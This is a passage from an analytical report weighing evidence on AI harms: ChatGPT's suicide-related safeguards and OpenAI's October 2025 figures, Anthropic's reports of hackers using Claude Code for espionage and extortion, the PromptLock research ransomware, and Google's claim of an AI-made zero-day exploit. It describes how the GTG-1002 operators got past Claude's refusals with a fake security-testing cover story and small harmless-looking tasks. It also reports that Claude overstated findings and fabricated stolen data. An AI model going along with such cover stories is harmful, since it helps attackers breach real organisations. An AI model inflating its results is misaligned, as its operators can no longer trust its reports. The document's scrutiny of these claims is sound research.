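On the day the parents filed the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which acknowledged that the company's safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. A week later, OpenAI set out plans for the next 120 days. These included sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they answer, and taking advice from over 90 physicians in 30 countries, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

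Wider access to the chat logs may explain more of the difference from the Belgian case than their existence does. La Libre had read logs in that case too, so their existence can't explain much. The Belgian widow was anonymous and had shown the conversations to a newspaper. The Raines gave their names and put excerpts in a court complaint, which journalists everywhere could quote and OpenAI could compare with its own records.

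Litigation looks like a better explanation, but Setzer's case suggests that a lawsuit doesn't guarantee a quick response. Character.AI made other safety changes, but it did not announce an end to open-ended chats for users under 18 until October 2025, a year after Garcia sued it and two months after the Raines sued OpenAI.

OpenAI also had far more users than Chai. Newser's *Widow Blames Husband's Death on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), citing Vice, gives Chai about 5 million users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million a week by October 2025, at least 160 times as many. If, for illustration, users of both services died by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, there would be about 500 deaths a year among Chai's users and 80,000 among ChatGPT's. Some of those people would have discussed their distress with the chatbot, and some would have received bad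 answers. A service of ChatGPT's size would therefore regularly see troubling cases even if it had never caused a death.

This helps explain why lawsuits accumulated against OpenAI, but not why the company responded to the Raine case the day it was filed. Size may also have sped up that response, because a company with OpenAI's money and public profile has more to lose from a lawsuit and can hire more clinicians to help it respond.

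Some of the work had also started before the lawsuit. OpenAI released GPT-5 earlier in August, before the Raines sued. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the original system card, a document describing the model's safety tests, had already mentioned efforts to build better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. The lawsuit may have sped up that work and pressed the company to publish it.

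The best single explanation for the speed of OpenAI's response is probably that it is a very large company and was being sued. But we cannot separate the effect of the lawsuit from that of the company's size with only three cases, because the Raine case involved both.

### What OpenAI measured in October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how often users showed signs of three kinds of trouble and compares an updated version of GPT-5 with older models.

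| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Automated test score, previous GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% to 97% |

Of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, and Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, both report more than a million. Multiplying this by 52 would not give an annual total, because many of the same people probably appear week after week. The three rows can't be added together either, because a user can show signs of more than one kind of trouble.

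To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing each kind of conversation and how the model should respond. It reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts and then looked for matches in users' conversations. The 0.15% figure for suicide covers users with explicit indicators of possible planning or intent, while the 0.05% figure for messages is broader and also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

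OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. One reason is that the conversations are so rare that false alarms make up a large share of what even an accurate detector flags. Suppose 1,000 of a million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector finds 900 of them but wrongly flags 600 of the other 999,000. It would then flag 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users, when the true share is 0.10%, and two-fifths of those flagged would be false positives. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but the post doesn't give its detector's error rates.

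The post also announced that OpenAI's standard tests for new models would begin to cover emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm, so ChatGPT had been through suicide-related tests before the Raine lawsuit. One likely gap in those tests was conversation length. OpenAI addressed this by building a set of difficult long conversations, on which it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. The new test for emotional reliance is closer to Garcia's complaint about Character.AI than to the Raines' central allegation.

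The scores in the table come from over 1,000 conversations per category that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad answers. A score of 91% therefore doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users receive a bad response. The scores also depend on OpenAI's idea of a good answer, because the company used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to assess it.

Psychiatrists and psychologists provided a somewhat more independent check. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. On the automated tests, the failure rate for psychosis and mania fell by almost 90%, from 73% to 8%. The two comparisons use different older models, so the figures needn't match, but the smaller improvement found by the clinicians is a reason to be cautious about the automated result. The clinicians reached the same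 verdict on a response 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI estimated that bad responses about suicide and self-harm in real conversations had fallen by 65%. Without a starting rate, this figure doesn't show how common bad responses still are.

A later lawsuit concerns a death that came after these changes. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the boy died by suicide in April 2026 and that his parents blame three months of conversations with ChatGPT. They say he had no history of mental health problems, so OpenAI might find it harder to argue, as it did about Raine, that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT. The parents' claims are allegations, and one death can't show whether the new tests reduced the number of bad responses. A model can pass a test that allows some failures and still fail very seriously in a particular conversation.

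OpenAI introduced parental controls and, in May 2026, a feature that lets ChatGPT contact another person if a user reports suicidal intentions. Babel's Ukrainian report *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI* notes that some of these features are available only to adults who opt in.

### From conversations to harm

OpenAI's percentages are the closest thing to a rate in this part of the record, but they measure what people type, not how many are harmed. Among the 1.2 million people in a week, some may have received help they wouldn't have looked for elsewhere, some may have become worse because of ChatGPT's answers, and many may have been unaffected. The figure could be 0.15% whichever group was largest, so its likelihood ratio for the claim that ChatGPT causes suicides is close to one. It also excludes anyone who was harmed without showing signs the detector recognised.

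To estimate a chatbot's effect on suicide, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who did not use it or who used a different version. Comparing all users with all non-users could mislead, because distressed people may turn to chatbots more often, which would make the chatbots look dangerous even if they were helping. Assigning people at random solves this problem, but suicide is so rare that the experiment would have to be enormous. If the suicide rate were 10 per 100,000 a year and a chatbot raised it to 11, researchers would need to follow about 16 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

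Researchers could instead measure something more common, such as suicidal thoughts reported in a survey. A developer about to release a safer model could give it to a random half of consenting users a few weeks early and survey both halves. This would estimate the safer model's benefit over the old one, but it would not show whether people would be better off without a chatbot. To test that, researchers could ask a random group of volunteers to stop using chatbots for a month, although they would probably have to exclude people in crisis, the people the lawsuits are about.

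Researchers could also compare how the mental health of 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds changed after Character.AI banned open-ended chats for minors. Teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another chatbot would make any effect harder to detect, and researchers would want the company's usage records to see how many did. Those records may now be harder to get because Character.AI has gone bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in October in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

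## The 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic says was mostly run by AI

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a 13-page report that Anthropic published on 13 November, describes how a group that the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large cyberattack with so little human involvement. Although it is the best-known case of hacking by an AI system, the public has only Anthropic's description of the logs, whereas in the chatbot lawsuits the families have some of the logs and a court can order the company to produce more.

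### The campaign as Anthropic describes it

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It counted roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that there were as many as four and that the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic told the newspaper that the hackers had not broken into any part of the US government but would not say whether they had tried.

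The group breached four of its 30 targets, a success rate of about 13%, which news reports have both overstated and understated. CyberScoop wrote that the group had used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations", which counts every target as a victim. *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, from the German technology news site heise, gives the impression that Anthropic prevented the attack altogether, although the company stopped it only after the successful intrusions.

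The operators chose the targets and built software that split each operation into small tasks and assigned them to copies of Claude. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept records that let the operators resume an operation or hand it to someone else. According to Anthropic, people stepped in at three main points: before Claude moved from surveying a system to attacking it, before it used stolen passwords to go further into a network, and when they decided which data to take and keep. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

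Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described these exchanges to the Journal. An operator might tell Claude to continue or stop, but might also write, "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" An operator who asks this is checking Claude's work as well as approving it.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks. The operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Each task was also small enough to look harmless on its own.

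Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It told the Journal it based this on the hackers' digital infrastructure and other clues, but The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* notes that the company did not explain the link to the Chinese state in its report. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using the subject to smear China.

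The company's wording has since varied. In a disclosure form for a congressional hearing in December 2025, Graham (2025), who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, called the campaign "CCP-sponsored", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) called it a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The change could reflect less confidence in who was responsible or just a new house style, since the company describes other groups the same way in that document.

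### The August extortion case

Three months before the espionage report, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The demands in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic writes elsewhere in the report that some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic gives no figure for any payments.

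In November, Anthropic presented GTG-1002 as an escalation from this case, in which it said humans had remained "very much in the loop" and directed operations. But Anthropic wrote in its August report that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take and how to word the demands, and that it analysed victims' finances to set the ransom. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In the espionage case, Anthropic says people made the strategic decisions. A reader of both reports could reasonably conclude that Claude had more freedom in the earlier case.

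The operators differed more clearly in how they worked. The criminal got help from Claude during live break-ins, while GTG-1002 built a system that could work on several targets at once with few interruptions. The August case was less automated but potentially affected more than four times as many organisations as the Journal's highest count for GTG-1002. Anthropic described both cases in similar language. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), its summary of the August report, had already called the criminal's use of AI unprecedented.

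### What the 80–90% figure measures

Anthropic's best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80–90% of the work. The full report applies this figure to "tactical operations", which excludes choosing targets and deciding whether to proceed. Anthropic's shorter post applies it to "the campaign", and *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’* (Smith, 2025) applies it to all the work done in the attack. Anthropic's evidence supports the claim about tactical operations much better than the broader ones.

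The company says it derived the figure from the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second. Claude also took in far more data than it output as text, which suggests it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

The speed of the requests shows that nobody typed each one by hand. Anthropic writes that it "proves" the model was working autonomously, but a simple script can also send several requests a second, so speed alone can't show whether Claude or the operators' own software decided what to do next. That software did control part of the operation, since by Anthropic's account it kept track of each attack and managed the move from one phase to the next.

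On 14 November, the day after publication, Anthropic corrected the request rate in its shorter post from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original wording had probably overstated the peak rate by a factor of hundreds or more. Anthropic did not change the 80–90% figure.

Claude's share of the work also depends on how it is measured. In the report's example of a break-in, Claude works for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Claude's share of the time was therefore between 86% (one hour against ten minutes) and 99% (four hours against two minutes). But the human used those minutes to review Claude's findings and approve the attack, so Claude made none of the decisions to proceed.

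The report has a second example, in which Claude copies and sorts the contents of a database. The table compares the two.

| Unit | Claude | Human | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the break-in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 86–99% |
| Time spent on the database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 86–99% |
| Steps listed for the break-in | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Steps listed for the database | 9 | 2 | 82% |
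| Approvals in either example | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Counting the listed steps puts Claude's shares of the work within Anthropic's range. That may be a coincidence, because Anthropic doesn't mention counting steps, and dividing the work differently would change the shares. Counting requests would put Claude's share above 99%, since it handled thousands of them and people made only a few decisions.

Neither example includes the time people spent building the system. Suppose that took 80 hours and the group used the system on 30 targets. This adds 2 hours and 40 minutes of human work per target. If Claude worked on a target for four hours and the human reviewed its findings for ten minutes, Claude's share of the total time would fall to about 59%.

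Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service, so it would also have missed any time operators spent checking results elsewhere. They probably needed to check, since the company reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the operators therefore had to validate all claimed results carefully, which would be difficult in two to ten minutes. The shorter post describes these errors more mildly, saying only that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and occasionally invented credentials or misdescribed public information as secret.

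Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about Anthropic's account. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of it plausible but probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the errors pointed to advanced automation under human direction rather than true autonomy.

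A more useful number would be how many organisations one operator could attack in a week with Claude and without it. Anthropic doesn't estimate this, and the difference could be large or small even if Claude's share was 80–90%. Claude could account for most of the time and still contribute little if it spent hours on work that an ordinary tool could have done in minutes.

### The objections

Reports like this from security companies usually include technical indicators, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, so that other organisations can check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission, according to heise. The technology news site The Stack quotes a specialist known as djnn, who complained that little of the information was verifiable.

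Anthropic can reply that it shared information privately with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. The hackers also relied on ordinary open-source tools, whose traces would match those of many legitimate security tests. But internet addresses and dates could still have helped defenders, and would have let outsiders check that the campaign took place. Anthropic published indicators for several other groups in September 2026, so publishing at least some is evidently possible. Even good indicators wouldn't have settled how autonomous the AI was, because a victim's records show what arrived over the network but not whether a person or an AI system decided to send it.

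Dan Tentler, founder of Phobos Group, thought the results were implausibly good. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why models give these attackers what they want "90% of the time" when other users get flattery, stonewalling and nonsense. However, the 80–90% figure describes Claude's share of the work, not how often it succeeded or complied. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused a request, and four break-ins from about 30 targets is not an especially good result. Unlike most users, these attackers also had purpose-built software and a cover story.

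Test results give Tentler's doubts some support. The Record cites a study that Anthropic worked on earlier in 2025 with scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, which found that almost no popular language models could attack a network of several machines on their own. GTG-1002's software may have supplied what those models lacked, or Claude may have improved in the meantime. Researchers could test these explanations by running old and new models inside the same software, but Anthropic has good reason not to release it.

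Other critics questioned the company's motives. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity researcher, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favour their own companies. LeCun accused Anthropic of trying to get open-source models regulated out of existence. According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, the White House's AI czar, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of a similar strategy in October, before the report came out.

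Anthropic stood to gain from the report because it sells AI and used the report to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence. But the report could also damage its reputation, since it describes hackers who got past Claude's safeguards with a cover story and broke into real organisations before the company stopped them. In The Record, Vineeta Sangaraju of the security company Black Duck asked why the safeguards had been so ineffective. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta competed with Anthropic and had released open models of its own. None of these motives is good evidence about what happened in September 2025.

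The tools are less disputed. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* quotes Beaumont as saying the hackers "aren't inventing something new here", and Anthropic agrees that they relied overwhelmingly on open-source software. heise mentions an existing package, Hexstrike, that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, but adds that such software still requires a great deal of human expertise.

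Others reply that the new element is who runs the tools. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security firm Sophos, told TechRadar that the attacker seemed to have used an AI agent in place of the person who would normally operate them. In his view, defenders face nothing new but have less time to notice an attack. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial and that the frightening part was the AI's coordination of them. Mitrokotsa was less impressed by the coordination and thought that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. If she is right, AI may not even have made the attacks much faster. On either view, GTG-1002 is an example of an old harm that AI may have made cheaper to carry out.

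### How much of the report stands up

The evidence that the hackers used AI is good. Anthropic has the logs, so it is unlikely to be wrong that they used Claude. Most critics don't dispute that Claude took part, only how much it did.

The evidence that the break-ins occurred is weaker because it all comes from Anthropic. No victim, government or other security company appears to have publicly confirmed them from its own records. The AI Incident Database lists 34 reports on the campaign, but news stories that repeat Anthropic's account do not confirm it further. The campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, attributes it to a "likely China nexus" group and otherwise closely follows Anthropic's description.

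The victims' silence should lower confidence in Anthropic's account only a little, because companies and governments often keep quiet about break-ins. A named victim publishing its own investigation would raise confidence much more than the silence lowers it.

The claim that AI made a difference has the weakest support. Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and such a group could probably have broken into some of these organisations without Claude. Card similarly observed in The Stack that attackers can still wreck badly protected organisations with simple scripts. Anthropic says Claude's work would have taken a human team vast amounts of time. This is plausible for tasks such as reading through stolen databases, but the company doesn't compare the campaign with the group's earlier ones or with those of similar groups.

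GTG-1002's choice of model is some indirect evidence that Claude helped. A security researcher known as the Grugq, quoted by The Stack, asked why Chinese hackers would need an American company's model if China was doing so well in AI. The Journal notes that hackers often prefer open-source AI, which is free and which they can modify to remove restrictions. GTG-1002 instead chose a model whose developer could watch what the group was doing and ban its accounts. The group presumably expected Claude to be enough of an improvement to justify that risk, although it could have been wrong.

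The harm is only partly established. Anthropic reports that the hackers stole passwords, system configurations and sensitive data, and it has evidence suggesting that they gave other teams lasting access. It doesn't name the victims or describe any consequences. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* suggests that Claude may have invented some of the information it claimed to have stolen. Since Anthropic validated the intrusions, at least some were probably real, but the public can't tell how much real data the hackers obtained.

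### Changes at Anthropic and a hearing in Congress

Anthropic improved its classifiers, the automated filters that flag suspicious use, and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It said it had also used lessons from the campaign in its policies on cyber harm. After the August extortion case, it had developed a new classifier and a new detection method and shared technical indicators with partners.

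These changes affect how Anthropic monitors its users more than how it tests its models. The company was already testing its models' hacking ability, and its shorter post cites evaluations that showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months. GTG-1002 gave evaluators a reason to test models inside purpose-built attack software as well as on their own. It is unclear whether any evaluators changed a test because of it.

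Politicians reacted quickly. On 26 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security called the operation "partially autonomous", a more cautious description than Anthropic's, in its press release *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). At the hearing on 17 December, members concentrated on Anthropic's report, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Andy Ogles, one of the subcommittee chairmen, told his colleagues, "If we don't get this right, we're screwed".

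### Similar cases, before and after

Other companies had found hackers using AI before Anthropic published its report. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity described a group, also believed to have links to China, that used language models in its operations. Volexity's president, Steven Adair, told the Journal that the hackers had used them to choose targets, write deceptive emails and produce malicious software. Google reported in early November that hackers linked to the Russian government had attacked Ukraine with an AI model that generated customised instructions for malware in real time. OpenAI's October report described attackers who used its models to write fairly basic prototypes of malicious software.

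None of these reports confirms GTG-1002, but they make it more plausible that state-linked groups were experimenting with AI at the time. Volexity's evidence complements Anthropic's because Volexity didn't have the AI company's logs and instead inferred the use of AI from the campaigns' speed and variety and from some nonsensical decisions. Google later inferred in a similar way that AI had a role in a 2026 zero-day exploit, which is code that uses a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. Volexity had "a high degree of confidence" in its conclusion but acknowledged that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. According to The Stack, it also published technical indicators.

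Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes at least 39 of Anthropic's numbered groups. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software hosted by a German research institute, links 37 of them to the report but omits GTG-20006 and GTG-50021. The report also covers influence operations, surveillance, fraud, weapons research and attempts to copy Claude's abilities, so many of the groups weren't hackers.

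These 39 groups don't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel activity it had found, not typical cases. As with the OECD's monitor, a longer list than in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that misuse increased.

The later cases provide better evidence for Anthropic's November 2025 claim that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks. That claim did not follow from the case of GTG-1002, which was experienced and well funded. The 2026 report describes a single French-speaking activist who used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 tracked targets and ran the campaign on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic also identified two university students among the operators of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group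 that targeted roughly 50 organisations. The students weren't complete beginners, since they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company.

Anthropic says it tries to measure "uplift", which it defines as how much more harm attackers cause with AI than without it, a measure close to counterfactual contribution. In practice, the company looks at the speed, scale and depth of each operation, without a comparison group of similar attackers who lacked AI. The activist's 14 successes therefore suggest some uplift, but nobody knows how many the activist would have had with only the publicly available hacking tools.

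One of the new cases, involving a Russian espionage group called GTG-20006, has some outside support. The group used AI in almost every part of its operations and took mail records from at least eight organisations. Anthropic says that in July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on one of the group's methods, and that public reporting is consistent with Anthropic's attribution of the activity. Microsoft's findings are stronger evidence that such attacks occurred than for any particular account of what Claude did.

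Anthropic is also more careful about autonomy in its 2026 report. It writes that people still make the decisions that matter most to them, such as choosing targets and working out how to profit from an attack. It describes autonomy and harm as "separate axes" and says that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

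## Two first cases inferred from computer code: PromptLock and the 2026 zero-day exploit

In two other well-known first cases, investigators had only computer code to work from, whereas Anthropic could read what GTG-1002's operators had typed to Claude. In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a university research project. In May 2026 Google announced that criminals had used AI to find an unknown software flaw and write a program to exploit it.

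Investigators can work out from a program's code what it would do, but rarely who wrote it or whether anyone has used it against a victim. How clearly the code shows the use of AI depends on what the programmer used AI for. A program that consults a language model while it runs normally contains prompts, the written instructions for the model, which anyone who opens the file may be able to read. PromptLock, the ransomware that ESET found, worked this way. If a programmer only uses a model to help write the code, the finished program may contain no trace of the model. Google thought this had happened with the 2026 exploit, so it had to rely largely on the style of the code.

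### PromptLock

ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov found PromptLock on the morning of 26 August 2025, and ESET announced it later that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025). It was on VirusTotal, a Google site where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to scan. ESET (2025) reported that PromptLock used an OpenAI model to write scripts that searched a computer, stole selected files and encrypted them. ESET had not seen it in any real attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. All ESET knew about its origin was that someone in the United States had uploaded it, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*.

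The uploaders were Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University (NYU), and his colleagues. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* explains that they had put their prototype on VirusTotal during testing without clearly marking it as academic work. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned this two days after its announcement. If so, ESET took another six days to update its post, on 3 September. The update said that the news supported ESET's belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, but that "our findings remain valid" and the samples were still "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware".

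*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that carries prompts instead of ready-made attack code. As it runs, a language model writes scripts to list the computer's files, pick out sensitive ones and then steal, encrypt or destroy them. The model checks whether each script worked, corrects it if necessary, and then writes a ransom note that mentions the victim's files.

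The researchers tested the program on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, with ten sensitive files hidden among a few hundred others. They used two open models from OpenAI. The larger one found 69% of the sensitive files on average and the smaller one found 63%. iTnews gives a range of 63% to 96%, but the 96% is how often the program successfully attacked the files it had already picked.

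The smaller model, whose name ESET had found in PromptLock, produced encryption scripts that ran successfully eight times, but only one implemented the cipher correctly. The researchers say an attacker could adapt the decryption software to most of these mistakes, although in rare cases the files could be impossible to recover. The larger model always implemented the cipher correctly but often refused to read private files.

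A complete attack used about 23,000 tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies charge for), which would cost about $0.70 at GPT-5 prices. According to the paper, commercial providers block such requests, so that price is somewhat theoretical. It also leaves out much of the work of a real attack. The researchers started the program on machines they already controlled, and it didn't break in, spread through a network or negotiate a ransom.

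### What survived the correction

The correction left only one of the four links of evidence, the use of AI, and strengthened it. The prompts in the files had already shown that the program used AI, and its developers then confirmed it. But there had been no attack and no victim, so there was no harm to which AI could have contributed. Even in the laboratory, AI's contribution is unclear, because ordinary ransomware encrypts files without a language model. Researchers would need to run ordinary ransomware on the same machines to find out what the model added.

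ESET's claim of a first depends on whether a "case" means an attack or a program. PromptLock was never an attack. Calling it the first program was reasonable in August 2025, but an older candidate appeared within weeks. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers at the security firm SentinelOne had presented MalTerminal, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware. According to eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory*, it contacts a since-retired OpenAI service. This suggests that somebody wrote MalTerminal before November 2023, and therefore before PromptLock, although PromptLock was published first.

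MalTerminal may not have been an attack either. TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* reports no evidence that anyone deployed it and suggests it could have been a proof of concept or a tool for authorised security tests. eSecurity Planet nevertheless writes that it shows adversaries experimenting "in real-world contexts". Many people had just made the same mistake with PromptLock, treating malicious code as evidence of a malicious user.

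The specialist press quickly reported the correction, including CyberScoop, iTnews and Tom's Hardware, which published *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*. But Tom's Hardware's original story, *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered*, assumed that criminals were behind the program and still had no correction in May 2026. The security vendor Splunk's page on PromptLock, *Analytics Story*, calls the program a proof of concept, but also the first known malware to use generative AI "for attack execution".

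The OECD monitor rightly classed PromptLock as a hazard, but it mislabelled two articles as incidents. The articles date from 5 and 6 September, after ESET's update, and one of them, from the broadcaster eNCA, still had a headline about the "first ever" AI-powered ransomware.

The original, mistaken claim that the malware was in the wild probably reached more people than the corrected version, though nobody has published readership figures for either. Raz told CyberScoop that "the fact that it was presented as in the wild really made coverage widespread".

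Some of the corrections made ESET's error sound worse than it was. iTnews wrote that ESET had assessed the files as functional ransomware from malicious actors, although ESET had told CyberScoop at the time that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept. Raz told iTnews that the alarm showed such systems were "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". ESET was wrong to leave readers with the impression of a criminal threat, but its experts had largely guessed what the files were. Both sides also had something to gain from the story, since ESET kept the credit for discovering a first and NYU could present the confusion as proof that its prototype was realistic.

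SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* offered Anthropic's August 2025 extortion case as the real example. The criminal in that case threatened to publish stolen data, so it doesn't clearly count as ransomware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) gave a better example of criminals and spies using PromptLock's general approach. Ten weeks after ESET announced PromptLock, it reported that attackers were using AI-enabled malware in active operations. PromptLock was a false alarm, but such operations may already have begun when ESET announced it.

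### Google's evidence for an AI-made exploit

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) describes several criminals who were planning a mass attack together. Google obtained a script they intended to use against a popular tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. The script used a zero-day flaw to get around two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, after the password. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw.

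Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. It did not believe they had used its own model, Gemini, so they probably used a model through another provider's service or on their own hardware. Google's published evidence is three features of the script and an argument about the kind of flaw, and each has a plausible alternative explanation.

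| Clue | Why it suggests AI | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An invented severity score | Language models often make up plausible details | The author estimated a score, perhaps to impress partners |
| Many tutorial-like comments | Models tend to explain code as if to a student | The author was writing for partners or had copied a tutorial |
| Textbook formatting and detailed help menus | The script resembles the code that models learn from | The author was tidy or used automatic formatting software |
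| A mistake in the program's logic | Models are good at noticing rules that contradict each other | A skilled person read the code, which is open to anyone |

The invented score is probably the best of these clues. Security specialists rate flaws on a public scale called CVSS, but a flaw unknown to the software's maker can't have an official rating yet, and a criminal has little need to include a rating in a working script. Google calls the score "hallucinated", though it doesn't explain how it ruled out a human estimate. The formatting is the weakest clue, because models learned it from human programmers.

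The three features of the script are also weaker evidence together than they seem, because they could have a single cause. A criminal who wrote the script by hand could have got all three by asking a chatbot to tidy and document it. Suppose each feature is five times as common in exploits written with AI as in others. If the features occurred independently, all three together would be 125 times as common, which would be very strong evidence. If one request produced all three, the combination might be little stronger evidence than a single feature.

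The claim that AI found the flaw is harder to support, because the script's style is evidence only about who wrote the script, and a person could have discovered the flaw first. Google's argument for AI discovery therefore depends mainly on the type of flaw. The tool's developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the rule requiring a second proof of identity. Google says that ordinary scanning tools tend to miss such mistakes because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, while advanced language models can notice them by working out what the developer intended. A model could therefore have found the flaw, but human experts also find logical mistakes by reading code.

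A former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency called the clues the "closest thing yet to a fingerprint" at a crime scene (Gupta, 2026, *What AI 'fingerprints' helped expose the 1st AI-made zero-day exploit?*). The comparison is generous because the clues would fit many models and some people, whereas a fingerprint can point to one person.

The same Google report gives better evidence of AI use in other malware. PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, contains a prompt and sends descriptions of the phone's screen to Gemini, which replies with where to tap. CANFAIL has comments that describe parts of its code as unused filler. Somebody who adds filler to hide malicious code has no obvious reason to label it, so a model probably wrote those comments.

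On the public evidence, the criminals probably used AI to write at least some of the zero-day script. It is much less certain that AI found the flaw or made a difference. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* quotes Google as saying that the group had "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation", so it evidently already knew how to attack many victims.

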